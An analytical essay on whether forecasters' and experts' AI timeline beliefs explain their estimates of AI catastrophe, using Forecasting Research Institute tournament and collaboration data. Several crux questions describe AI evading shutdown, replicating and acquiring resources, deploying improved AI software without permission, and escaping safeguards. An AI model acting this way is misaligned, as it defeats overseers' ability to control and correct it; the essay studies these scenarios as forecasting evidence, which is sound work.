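# Whether forecasters' and experts' AI timeline beliefs drive their catastrophe estimates

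## The two studies and the size of the disagreement

AI timelines are beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or power. Catastrophe estimates are the probabilities people give to AI killing much or all of humanity by some date, usually 2100. In public debate, people who give AI a high chance of ending humanity tend to expect powerful AI soon, so their timelines may be driving their risk estimates. Most of the evidence on this question comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them.

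If beliefs about timelines drive estimates of catastrophe, the dispute over AI risk is largely about the pace of AI progress, and watching that progress should settle much of it. If they don't, powerful AI could arrive when the worried side expects and the two sides could still disagree about as much as before.

The pace of AI progress has already surprised people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Three years earlier, domain experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions resolving within two years. People whose risk estimates were low because they expected slow progress now have a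 reason to raise them, but those who had other grounds for a low estimate may not.

### Two parts of one number

Call an AI system dangerous if it is capable of causing the catastrophe in question. Then any estimate of the risk by 2100 is the product of two others:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(dangerous AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given dangerous AI by 2100)

A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Ana puts the chance of dangerous AI by 2100 at 80% and the chance of catastrophe, given such AI, at 25%, so her risk estimate is 20%. Ben's is 1%, which he could have reached in two ways. He might share Ana's 25% but put the chance of dangerous AI by 2100 at only 4%, or share her 80% but put the chance of catastrophe, given such AI, at 1.25%.

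Now suppose both of them learn that dangerous AI will certainly exist by 2100. Ana's estimate becomes 25%. If Ben's doubts were about whether such AI would arrive, his estimate also becomes 25%, and they agree. If his doubts were about what would happen afterwards, his estimate becomes 1.25%, and the gap between them widens.

The two parts are not fully separate, because the arrival date also affects the second. AI that arrives in 2040 has sixty years to cause a catastrophe before the cut-off, compared with ten for AI that arrives in 2090. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that dangerous AI is coming this century, and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% in each year after it arrives. If she expects it in 2040 and he expects it in 2090, her risk estimate is about 26% and his is about 5%. An earlier arrival also leaves less time to learn how to make such systems safe, which could raise the yearly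 risk.

Three tests can help to tell these cases apart, and each has a blind spot.

- **Holding the date fixed.** People give their risk estimate on the supposition that advanced AI exists by some year, say 2070. If timelines explain everything, the estimates should meet. If they stay apart, something else is probably at work, though "by 2070" still lets one person picture 2035 and another 2069.
- **Looking at events before 2030.** People say how far the answers to near-term questions would move their estimates. This shows whether evidence due soon could close the gap. It can't rule out a disagreement about dates that only becomes visible in 2050.
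- **Removing the 2100 cut-off.** If skeptics expect the same dangers, only later, their estimates should climb towards the other side's once the window is long enough. But two people can agree about the next thousand years and still disagree about what would follow if powerful AI came in 2040.

### The tournament

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported the forecasts of 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other threats.

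*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, FRI's research director, described the format. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. FRI then merged the teams, and in the last stage each team saw what the others had forecast. At every stage people could revise their forecasts, and FRI asked them to write down their reasons.

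Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants for accuracy. For questions beyond 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast and scored better the closer they came. FRI also gave prizes for good written rationales, so that participants had a reason to persuade others. Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting the group's forecasts, even if those forecasts are wrong.

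The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' estimates were nearly six times as high for catastrophe and about eight times as high for extinction, although the two groups' dates for advanced AI were only 14 years apart.

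In the interview, Karger said that nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.07%, a ratio of about seven. That is nearly as large as the ratio for AI, but disagreement about when the technology will arrive can't explain it, because nuclear weapons already exist. The two groups gave almost identical estimates for natural causes such as asteroids, around 0.004%, so the experts weren't more pessimistic about everything. Perhaps people who already think a man-made danger is large are more likely to study it. However, the tournament had only about ten nuclear experts, and a ratio between two such small medians is unreliable.

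Months of argument barely changed anyone's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would show them to be wrong. As evidence, the researchers note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried everybody else was.

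### The collaboration

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller, more intense follow-up. It was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

FRI recruited eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, where each had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had argued the case well. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

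The work lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On these calls, each tried to summarise the other's view and find questions that might change their minds.

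The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition is much stricter than the tournament's definition of catastrophe, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

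| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Almost all of the change came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they did not clearly move toward the concerned group.

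Three of the six gave as a reason how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. One of them was thinking of a slowdown or halt in AI capabilities research, which is partly about timelines. The others who gave reasons cited how often other species have died out since humans arose, and the possibility of an AI takeover that stops short of catastrophe.

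The gap also remains large when the question allows for survivors. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% among the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey, gives some idea of how much of this large disagreement timelines might explain. It surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (a tenth of humanity dead within five years) at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so experts do think speed matters, by a factor of about five. Multiplying the skeptics' 0.12% by five gives 0.6%, while reaching 20% would take a factor of more than 160. The comparison is rough, since the outcomes and the people differ, and a skeptic who thought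 dangerous AI nearly impossible this century would have much further to move than the median panel member.

### What such samples can't show

A correlation between the 22 participants' forecast dates and their risk estimates would be weak evidence about experts in general, because FRI chose people whose views on risk were far apart. In a group chosen this way, any trait more common among worried people than unworried ones will look strongly linked to risk estimates. Early dates may be one such trait, and working in AI safety may be another.

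A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose the correlation between early dates and high risk estimates among all AI experts were a weak 0.2, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If both beliefs follow bell curves, a study that recruited only from the top and bottom 5% of risk estimates would find a correlation of about 0.4. With 22 people, the margin of error would run from roughly 0 to 0.7.

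The tournament's sample was broader, but it wasn't random either. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Track records don't help decide whom to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions to resolve, accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

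### Whether the two sides had understood each other

Many readers of the tournament results explained the deadlock more simply, saying that the participants had never properly debated the issue. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them were new to the case for AI extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw discussion decline over the months. Others worried instead that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

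If any of this were the main problem, the collaboration should have helped. It had more hours per topic, experts whom Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved, and moderators to keep people talking. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave mostly the same lists. Both said the best skeptical arguments were that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the arguments for the danger are largely theoretical. Both said the best arguments for concern were that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue human goals, and that competition makes developers careless.

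Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the objection, which seems about right. Karger went further in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, saying that the hypothesis could be rejected and that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have done what 50 to 100 had not. But being able to summarise an argument is only weak evidence of having absorbed it. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. Choosing experts through a foundation worried about AI risk also answers the complaint that the wrong experts took part, but it makes the sample less typical of the field.

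One mismatch between the lists bears directly on timelines. The skeptics included among their own best arguments the claim that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, even if such AI comes eventually. FRI's summary of how the concerned group understood the skeptics' case doesn't include this claim. A couple of concerned participants mentioned doubts about explosive economic growth, which is a similar argument, but as a group they described the skeptics as thinking catastrophe unlikely and largely left out the part about it coming later.

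## Whether risk estimates converge when the date of advanced AI is held fixed

In the tournament, FRI asked when a single AI system would first meet four conditions: reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, answering questions well across many fields, doing well on programming problems typical of job interviews, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with FRI about the tournament (XPT), reports a median answer of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. The 14-year gap is small compared with each group's 90% range, which ran from 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and from 2029 to 2100 for experts.

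FRI also asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, would say by various dates that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. A follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023 added two more milestones, AGI itself and transformative AI. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as deeply as such systems would. It counted transformative AI as having arrived in a year when inflation-adjusted world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak.

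| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: median date | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 15% |

Only nine AI experts in the tournament gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom. The survey reached 23 AI experts and 78 superforecasters, but they weren't rewarded for accuracy and didn't work on their answers together.

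Experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Different AGI dates alone could explain this gap only if nearly all the danger came from AGI that arrives by about 2030. Experts thought AGI by 2030 nine times as likely as superforecasters did, but that ratio falls to 2.2 by 2050 and 1.2 by 2100, and risk by 2100 depends on arrivals throughout the century. If straight lines join the three forecasts, starting from zero in 2022, the experts' figures imply an average of about 39 years with AGI before 2100 and the superforecasters' about 26. If every such year carried the same small risk, the experts' risk estimate would be about one and a half times the superforecasters'.

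Timeline estimates depend heavily on the milestone. Superforecasters thought advanced AI was as likely as not to exist by 2060, but they gave transformative AI, an economic milestone, only a 3.8% chance by 2070. The two groups' survey answers also differ most on transformative AI, by a factor of about four. Their disagreement about dates may therefore partly be a disagreement about how much capable AI would change the world, which is close to their disagreement about risk.

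The factor of four is unreliable, though. In the same survey, AI experts gave a 15% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only a 5% chance by 2100. The 2100 figure can't be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3% by 2100, so the two groups nearly agree when the question is worded with that date.

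### Supposing AGI by 2070

FRI asked survey respondents to suppose that AGI had arisen by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. It repeated both questions for transformative AI. In a companion post on AI risk, Hadshar compares the answers with the same respondents' tournament forecasts of extinction from AI.

| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
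|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, nothing supposed | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

FRI concludes that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecast because it rises from 0.225% to 1%. Both figures come from superforecasters who took the survey. The better-known 0.38% is the median of all the superforecasters who forecast AI extinction in the tournament, and 1% is only 2.6 times that figure. AI experts' estimate triples from 2% to 6% given AGI and rises by half given transformative AI. Their samples for the 2% and 6% match almost as closely as the superforecasters' do, with 21 and 23 people respectively.

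When superforecasters and AI experts both assume that AGI arrives by 2070, their risk estimates are closer as a ratio but still differ. The gap in percentage points widens, from under two to five. Superforecasters' estimate under this assumption is lower than AI experts' estimate without it.

It is less clear how much of the rise is real, because the survey question didn't specify the cause of extinction. A nuclear war or an engineered plague would count, whereas the tournament question was only about AI. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster in the tournament put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert, across all fields, put it at 6%. Superforecasters and AI experts gave the same respective figures in the survey when they supposed AGI by 2070. Taken literally, the answers suggest that AGI makes no difference to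 extinction risk.

Superforecasters thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or pathogens, so many of them probably had extinction from AI in mind. Still, the assumption of AGI could have raised their risk estimate as much as fourfold or barely changed it. Neither reading supports the timelines explanation, because if the superforecasters' 1% estimate included other causes of extinction, their estimate for AI alone was even lower.

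With a deadline of 2200, it matters less if people picture AGI arriving in different years before 2070, and the ratio between the two groups' estimates given AGI falls from six to 2.3. Some of the sixfold gap therefore seems to reflect disagreement about how long a catastrophe would take to unfold after AGI arrives. But other dangers also accumulate over two centuries, and if respondents counted them, the estimates could have moved closer for reasons unrelated to AI.

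### Exchanging forecasts of explosive growth

The collaboration is a harder test because its two groups disagreed much more about timelines. FRI asked both groups for the probability of transformative growth by 2070, using the tournament survey's 15% threshold. Growth counted only if it took output above its previous peak, which excluded mere rebounds from recessions.

The median forecast was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the two groups' ranges did not overlap, since the highest forecast from a skeptic was 11.2% and the lowest from a concerned participant was 15%. Across all 22 people, the correlation between forecasts of growth and estimates of risk was 0.72, although the way FRI chose the participants would have inflated it.

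If timelines drive risk estimates, giving each group the other's forecast of growth should bring their risk estimates much closer together. A person's overall risk estimate is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(catastrophe) = P(growth) × P(catastrophe, given growth) + P(no growth) × P(catastrophe, given no growth)

FRI asked participants for the risk given growth and calculated the risk given no growth from their other answers. The median skeptic's risk estimate was 0.5% with growth and 0.1% without it. If the skeptic adopted the concerned group's 43% chance of growth, their overall risk estimate would be 0.43 × 0.5% + 0.57 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%.

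| Group | Risk with growth | Risk without growth | Overall, with own forecast of growth | Overall, with the other group's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| Concerned | 26% | 19.75% | 22.4% | 19.9% |

The exchange more than doubles the skeptics' risk estimate, but the increase is less than 0.2 percentage points, and the gap between the groups is about 22 points. Even the most extreme exchange wouldn't close the gap. A skeptic certain of transformative growth would put the risk at 0.5%, while a concerned participant certain that it won't happen would put it at 19.75%, about forty times as high.

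The tournament survey supports the same conclusion. If superforecasters kept their other views but adopted the AI experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2070, their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would rise from 0.225% to about 0.29%.

These calculations use group medians, and the median forecast of growth and the median risk given growth may come from different people. This matters little for the skeptics. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Ash, gave almost exactly the median figures: a 2% chance of growth, a 0.1% risk overall, and a 0.5% risk if the growth happens. Ash would move to about 0.27%. Another, Dean, thought growth would slightly lower the risk and would go from 1% to about 0.9%. Four of the eleven skeptics wouldn't move, because growth made no difference to their estimates.

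Six of the eleven concerned participants said that growth would lower their risk estimates, so the group's medians, 26% with growth and 19.75% without it, are misleading. Vincent gave growth a 35% chance and put the risk at 60% with it and 13.9% without it, for an overall risk of 30%. With the skeptics' 2% chance of growth, this would fall by half, to about 15%. Stella gave growth a 52% chance and put the risk at 1% with it and 19.8% without it, for an overall risk of 10%. With the skeptics' growth forecast, this would nearly double, to about 19%. Beliefs about growth therefore strongly affect some concerned participants' risk estimates, but adopting the skeptics' growth forecast would move some of them further from the skeptics' estimates of risk.

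A bigger weakness is that transformative growth is a poor stand-in for the arrival of dangerous AI. Vincent expected useful systems to spread slowly through the economy, so he thought growth might stay gradual even as AI became very dangerous. FRI's rules also excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. If AI killed everyone in 2045, before the economy took off, that would count as a world without transformative growth.

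The concerned group's 19.75% therefore includes futures in which AI arrives early and kills everyone first. It doesn't show how worried they would be if they thought dangerous AI was a century away, and they might be much less worried. The skeptics' 0.5% may understate the risk they see in early AI, because it covers only worlds where people have kept enough control of AI to profit from it, and those may be safer than other worlds with early AI. Both flaws make timelines look less important than they are. The survey question about AGI avoids them, because AGI could arrive without any measured growth, and the answers were still 1% and 6%.

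### Why growth worries some people and reassures others

Ten people, five concerned participants and five skeptics, said that transformative growth would raise their estimate of the risk. Eight people, six concerned participants and two skeptics, said it would lower their estimate. Four people, all skeptics, said it would make no difference.

People who would raise their estimates mostly saw growth as evidence of powerful AI. Vincent thought that AI good enough to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI good enough to end the world. Hank, a skeptic, suggested that if the whole world shared the technology behind the boom, society might be more vulnerable when something went wrong with it.

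Stella drew the opposite conclusion from FRI's rule about human control, reasoning that if only output under human control counts, transformative growth means people have built extremely capable AI and worked out how to manage it. A catastrophe would then require a later, more powerful system to escape the existing safeguards and the earlier systems to fail to invent new safeguards. Xander, also in the concerned group, thought a year of such growth would mean that AGI, and almost certainly something far beyond it, already existed and hadn't killed everyone. That would lower Xander's estimate from 35% to perhaps 25%.

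Flint, one of the four skeptics who saw no effect, expected any extinction to come from AI with badly wrong goals and didn't see how economic growth was relevant. But Flint allowed that fast growth might be a sign that AI had become influential before adequate controls existed.

All of these people treated growth as a clue to what else had happened by 2070, and none argued that a larger economy is itself dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their question could also be read more narrowly, as asking how much the event would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. They illustrate the difference with AI regulation. New rules might make AI safer, but a forecaster who learns that the US government has passed them might become more worried, because something alarming probably prompted the rules. Based on what participants wrote, FRI believes that most of them used the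 broader reading, which includes what the event suggests about the rest of the world.

Isolating the effect of the date would require moving the arrival of AI from 2090 to 2040 and changing nothing else. But someone told that AGI exists by 2070 might also infer that it was easier to build than they had thought, that governments didn't stop it, or that safety researchers had less time. Any of these could raise a skeptic's estimate, so even the superforecasters' fourfold increase, if it is real, doesn't isolate the date's effect.

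The same problem limits what the exchange calculation can predict. It changes the skeptics' growth forecast but keeps their risk estimates of 0.5% and 0.1%. In practice, a skeptic would need evidence to move from 2% to 43%, perhaps AI that could do most scientific research without help. That evidence might also change the skeptic's mind about how dangerous such AI would be.

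## Whether events before 2030 would close the gap

Such strong evidence might arrive soon, so the collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. All of them except the question about growth by 2070 were due to be answered by about 2030.

Participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants later had about an hour for each of four questions, three of which largely repeated earlier ones. For every question, they gave the probability of a yes and their risk estimate if the answer was yes. FRI calculated their risk estimate if the answer was no, as it had for growth.

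### How FRI scored the questions

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much a person expects the answer to change their own risk estimate. An event that would greatly change someone's estimate has a low VOI if they think it almost impossible. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026), which tests how well AI models think up such questions, explains that FRI chose VOI because some older measures ignore how likely the event is.

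VOI = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new estimate is from an old one:

D(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will be replicating itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happened, their estimate would rise to 28%; if it didn't, their estimate would fall to 15.7%. The question's value of information (VOI), which FRI calculates using base-10 logarithms, is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so this question achieves 2.1% of the maximum, which made it a strong question by the study's standards.

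FRI chose a logarithmic score because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The larger move still scores nearly nine times as high. But as a percentage of the maximum score, the smaller move scores about six times as high, so these percentages are better for comparing skeptics with concerned participants.

A question's value of discrimination (VOD) is how much its answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. FRI measures the disagreement between estimates a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a).

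VOD = disagreement now − [P(yes) × disagreement if yes + P(no) × disagreement if no]

If VOD is negative, learning the answer should increase the two people's disagreement. They will usually also disagree about P(yes), so FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds.

The report gives a hypothetical example of a disagreement about timelines. Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance and puts the risk at 1%, but would raise that to 60% if AGI arrived. Finding out whether AGI arrives would remove about 40% of their disagreement in expectation.

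### Blake and Yael

None of the real questions came close to 40%. The strongest was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could effectively plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

FRI calculated the VOD of this question for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median pair, by percentage of disagreement removed, was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group. Blake put the probability of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.176 and 0.460, is 0.285, which is a probability of 22.17%.

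| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement on FRI's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected after the answer | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The report says that the gap should shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives about 21.7. The lower figure comes from taking 5.35% off 22.7, but 5.35% is the expected fall on FRI's logarithmic measure of disagreement. When the gap is measured in percentage points, the expected fall is about 4.6%.

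Even this small fall depends on whose forecast of the event is right. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to fall on average. With Blake's 15%, it drops to about 20.9. A question can therefore be expected to narrow a gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is. This makes VOD a reasonable test of whether different expectations for 2030 explain the gap.

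If the answer is yes, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen by more than seven points. If it is no, the gap would narrow, almost entirely because Yael would become less worried. The gap between the group medians would also narrow after a no, because the concerned group's median would fall to 22.78% while the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%. A yes would raise the skeptics' median to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

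Some concerned participants linked this question to timelines. Xander would add ten percentage points if the answer were yes, because that would mean powerful AI was closer. Riley thought a yes would shorten timelines but also make an adequate political response more likely, and couldn't say which effect would be larger. Zoe would be slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch the behaviour by 2030. James, a skeptic, objected that a model might barely have the three abilities, might never use them outside a test, and might harm nobody if it did.

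### Progress in AI capabilities

Most questions about future AI capabilities scored worse. The risk estimates below are group medians, and the last column shows the median across the 121 pairs. A minus sign means the answer would increase the disagreement.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes / if no | Skeptics, if yes / if no | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 22.78% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.35% |
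| AI assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 25% / 20% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.81% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI software unasked | 30% / 20.71% | 0.21% / 0.1% | 1.58% |
| Computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 32% / 23.06% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.43% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.09% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | −1.01% |
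| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.1% | −1.64% |

Skeptics expected faster progress than the concerned group on some milestones. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance to the coding milestone, in which AI writes long, reliable programs, and the median concerned participant gave it 65%. For mathematics, where AI had to supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture or to an unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem, skeptics gave 20% and the concerned group 10%. Expectations for coding therefore don't explain why the groups differ about two-hundredfold on existential risk.

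Many participants thought that 4% growth had little to do with AI risk, and several pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast before. The question about AI writing AI counted only cases where an AI improved AI software without being asked and deployed the result without permission. Nearly everyone agreed that this would be a bad sign, but the median forecast of its probability was only 10% among concerned participants and 2% among skeptics.

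The question about sudden efficiency gains was a partial exception. It had the second-highest median VOD, after the replication question, although it ranked lower by percentage. Participants doubted that such a fast gain could happen unless AI was finding ways to improve itself, so both sides would take a yes answer as a sign that far more powerful AI was close. Even so, a yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate to only 0.3%, and a no would leave the median concerned participant's estimate at about 23%.

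The concerned group's answers to two questions about a slowdown suggest that the pace of AI does affect its risk estimates. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 10% if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, and at 9% if governments enforced an international pause of at least six months. The skeptics' figures would be 0.05% and 0.09%. The fall in investment would more than halve the concerned group's estimate but still leave it about 200 times the skeptics'. Participants may have seen a pause as a sign that governments were taking the danger seriously, so delay may not explain all of its effect.

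The low scores might be due to FRI's choice of questions, so a second search is useful. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and wrote 75 questions about AI and human extinction. Eight superforecasters then rated some of these against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative.

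The most informative 2030 question was about concrete harm, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. It reached 3.55% of the maximum VOI, compared with 0.27% for a popular question about a bet on the Turing test and 0.14% for one about machines matching human intelligence. Superforecasters apparently expect to learn much more from seeing AI do damage than from seeing it reach a milestone. The experts in the study put more value on questions about advanced capabilities and alignment, so milestones may matter more to people who are already worried. McCaslin and colleagues treat this contrast as weak evidence because one group had eight raters and the other was also small.

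### The people each side trusts

In the collaboration, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and would put the risk at 1% if it happened.

The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, would say by 2030 that their risk estimates had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance, and their own risk estimate would be 6% if it happened and about 32% if it didn't. The median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change either way, whereas the concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters.

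The question of whether researchers would halve their estimates also did the most to increase disagreement within pairs. Riley, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, would fall to 15% after a yes and rise to 33.8% after a no. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move either way. A yes would therefore bring them closer, but Riley gave it a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, so FRI's method sets the probability at about 5%. Because a no is much more likely, their disagreement rises by about 10% in expectation.

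Rosenberg and colleagues think that if superforecasters raised their estimates, participants would mainly treat this as a sign that surprising new information had come to light, and less as a reason to conform. That is plausible, but it leaves the role of timelines open. Superforecasters might raise their estimates because powerful AI had arrived early, or because it had turned out to be harder to control than they had assumed. A skeptic who followed them would be responding to the pace of AI only in the first case.

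### How reliable the scores are

The quick version gave participants ten minutes, a short time to work out how an event in 2029 should change a forecast for 2100. The median concerned participant gave the replication question a 40% chance in that version and 25% in the hour-long one, although the wording was almost the same. Another repeated question was about two AI disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage. The concerned group's median forecast for 2100 if both happened was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one, so the same event appeared to raise the group's concern in one version and lower it in the other.

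The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) warns in *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the report, that the same participant sometimes gave different starting estimates of overall risk for different cruxes. When FRI resampled its participants to see how much the rankings owed to chance, the concerned group's top few questions held up well. Most of the skeptics' ranking was noise, though their question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples.

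Some questions may be more informative for particular individuals than the group medians suggest. When FRI picked each person's most informative question, the median score was 5.29% of the maximum for concerned participants and 9.53% for skeptics. But picking the best of more than thirty noisy scores for each person tends to exaggerate how informative the chosen question is.

FRI also asked about each event separately. If AI replicated itself, wrote its own successors and swung an election, the combined effect on a skeptic might be much larger than the effect of any one of these events. The separate scores can't simply be added, because if one of these events happens, the others are more likely to happen too.

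A more basic problem is that skeptics with such low estimates can't consistently think they are likely to raise them much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to reaching the concerned group's 20%. Otherwise, their estimate should already be higher. During the study, one skeptic guessed that there was a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so they decided that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

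A skeptic who doubted only that dangerous AI would come this century would therefore also report small expected changes. The estimates skeptics gave assuming a yes answer tell us more, because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. For the median skeptic, the highest of these was 1.3%, which assumed the two AI disasters in the hour-long version. Someone who doubted only the timing should have raised their estimate much more on learning that AI was already killing people on that scale, unless they thought the systems responsible were still far from able to cause an existential catastrophe.

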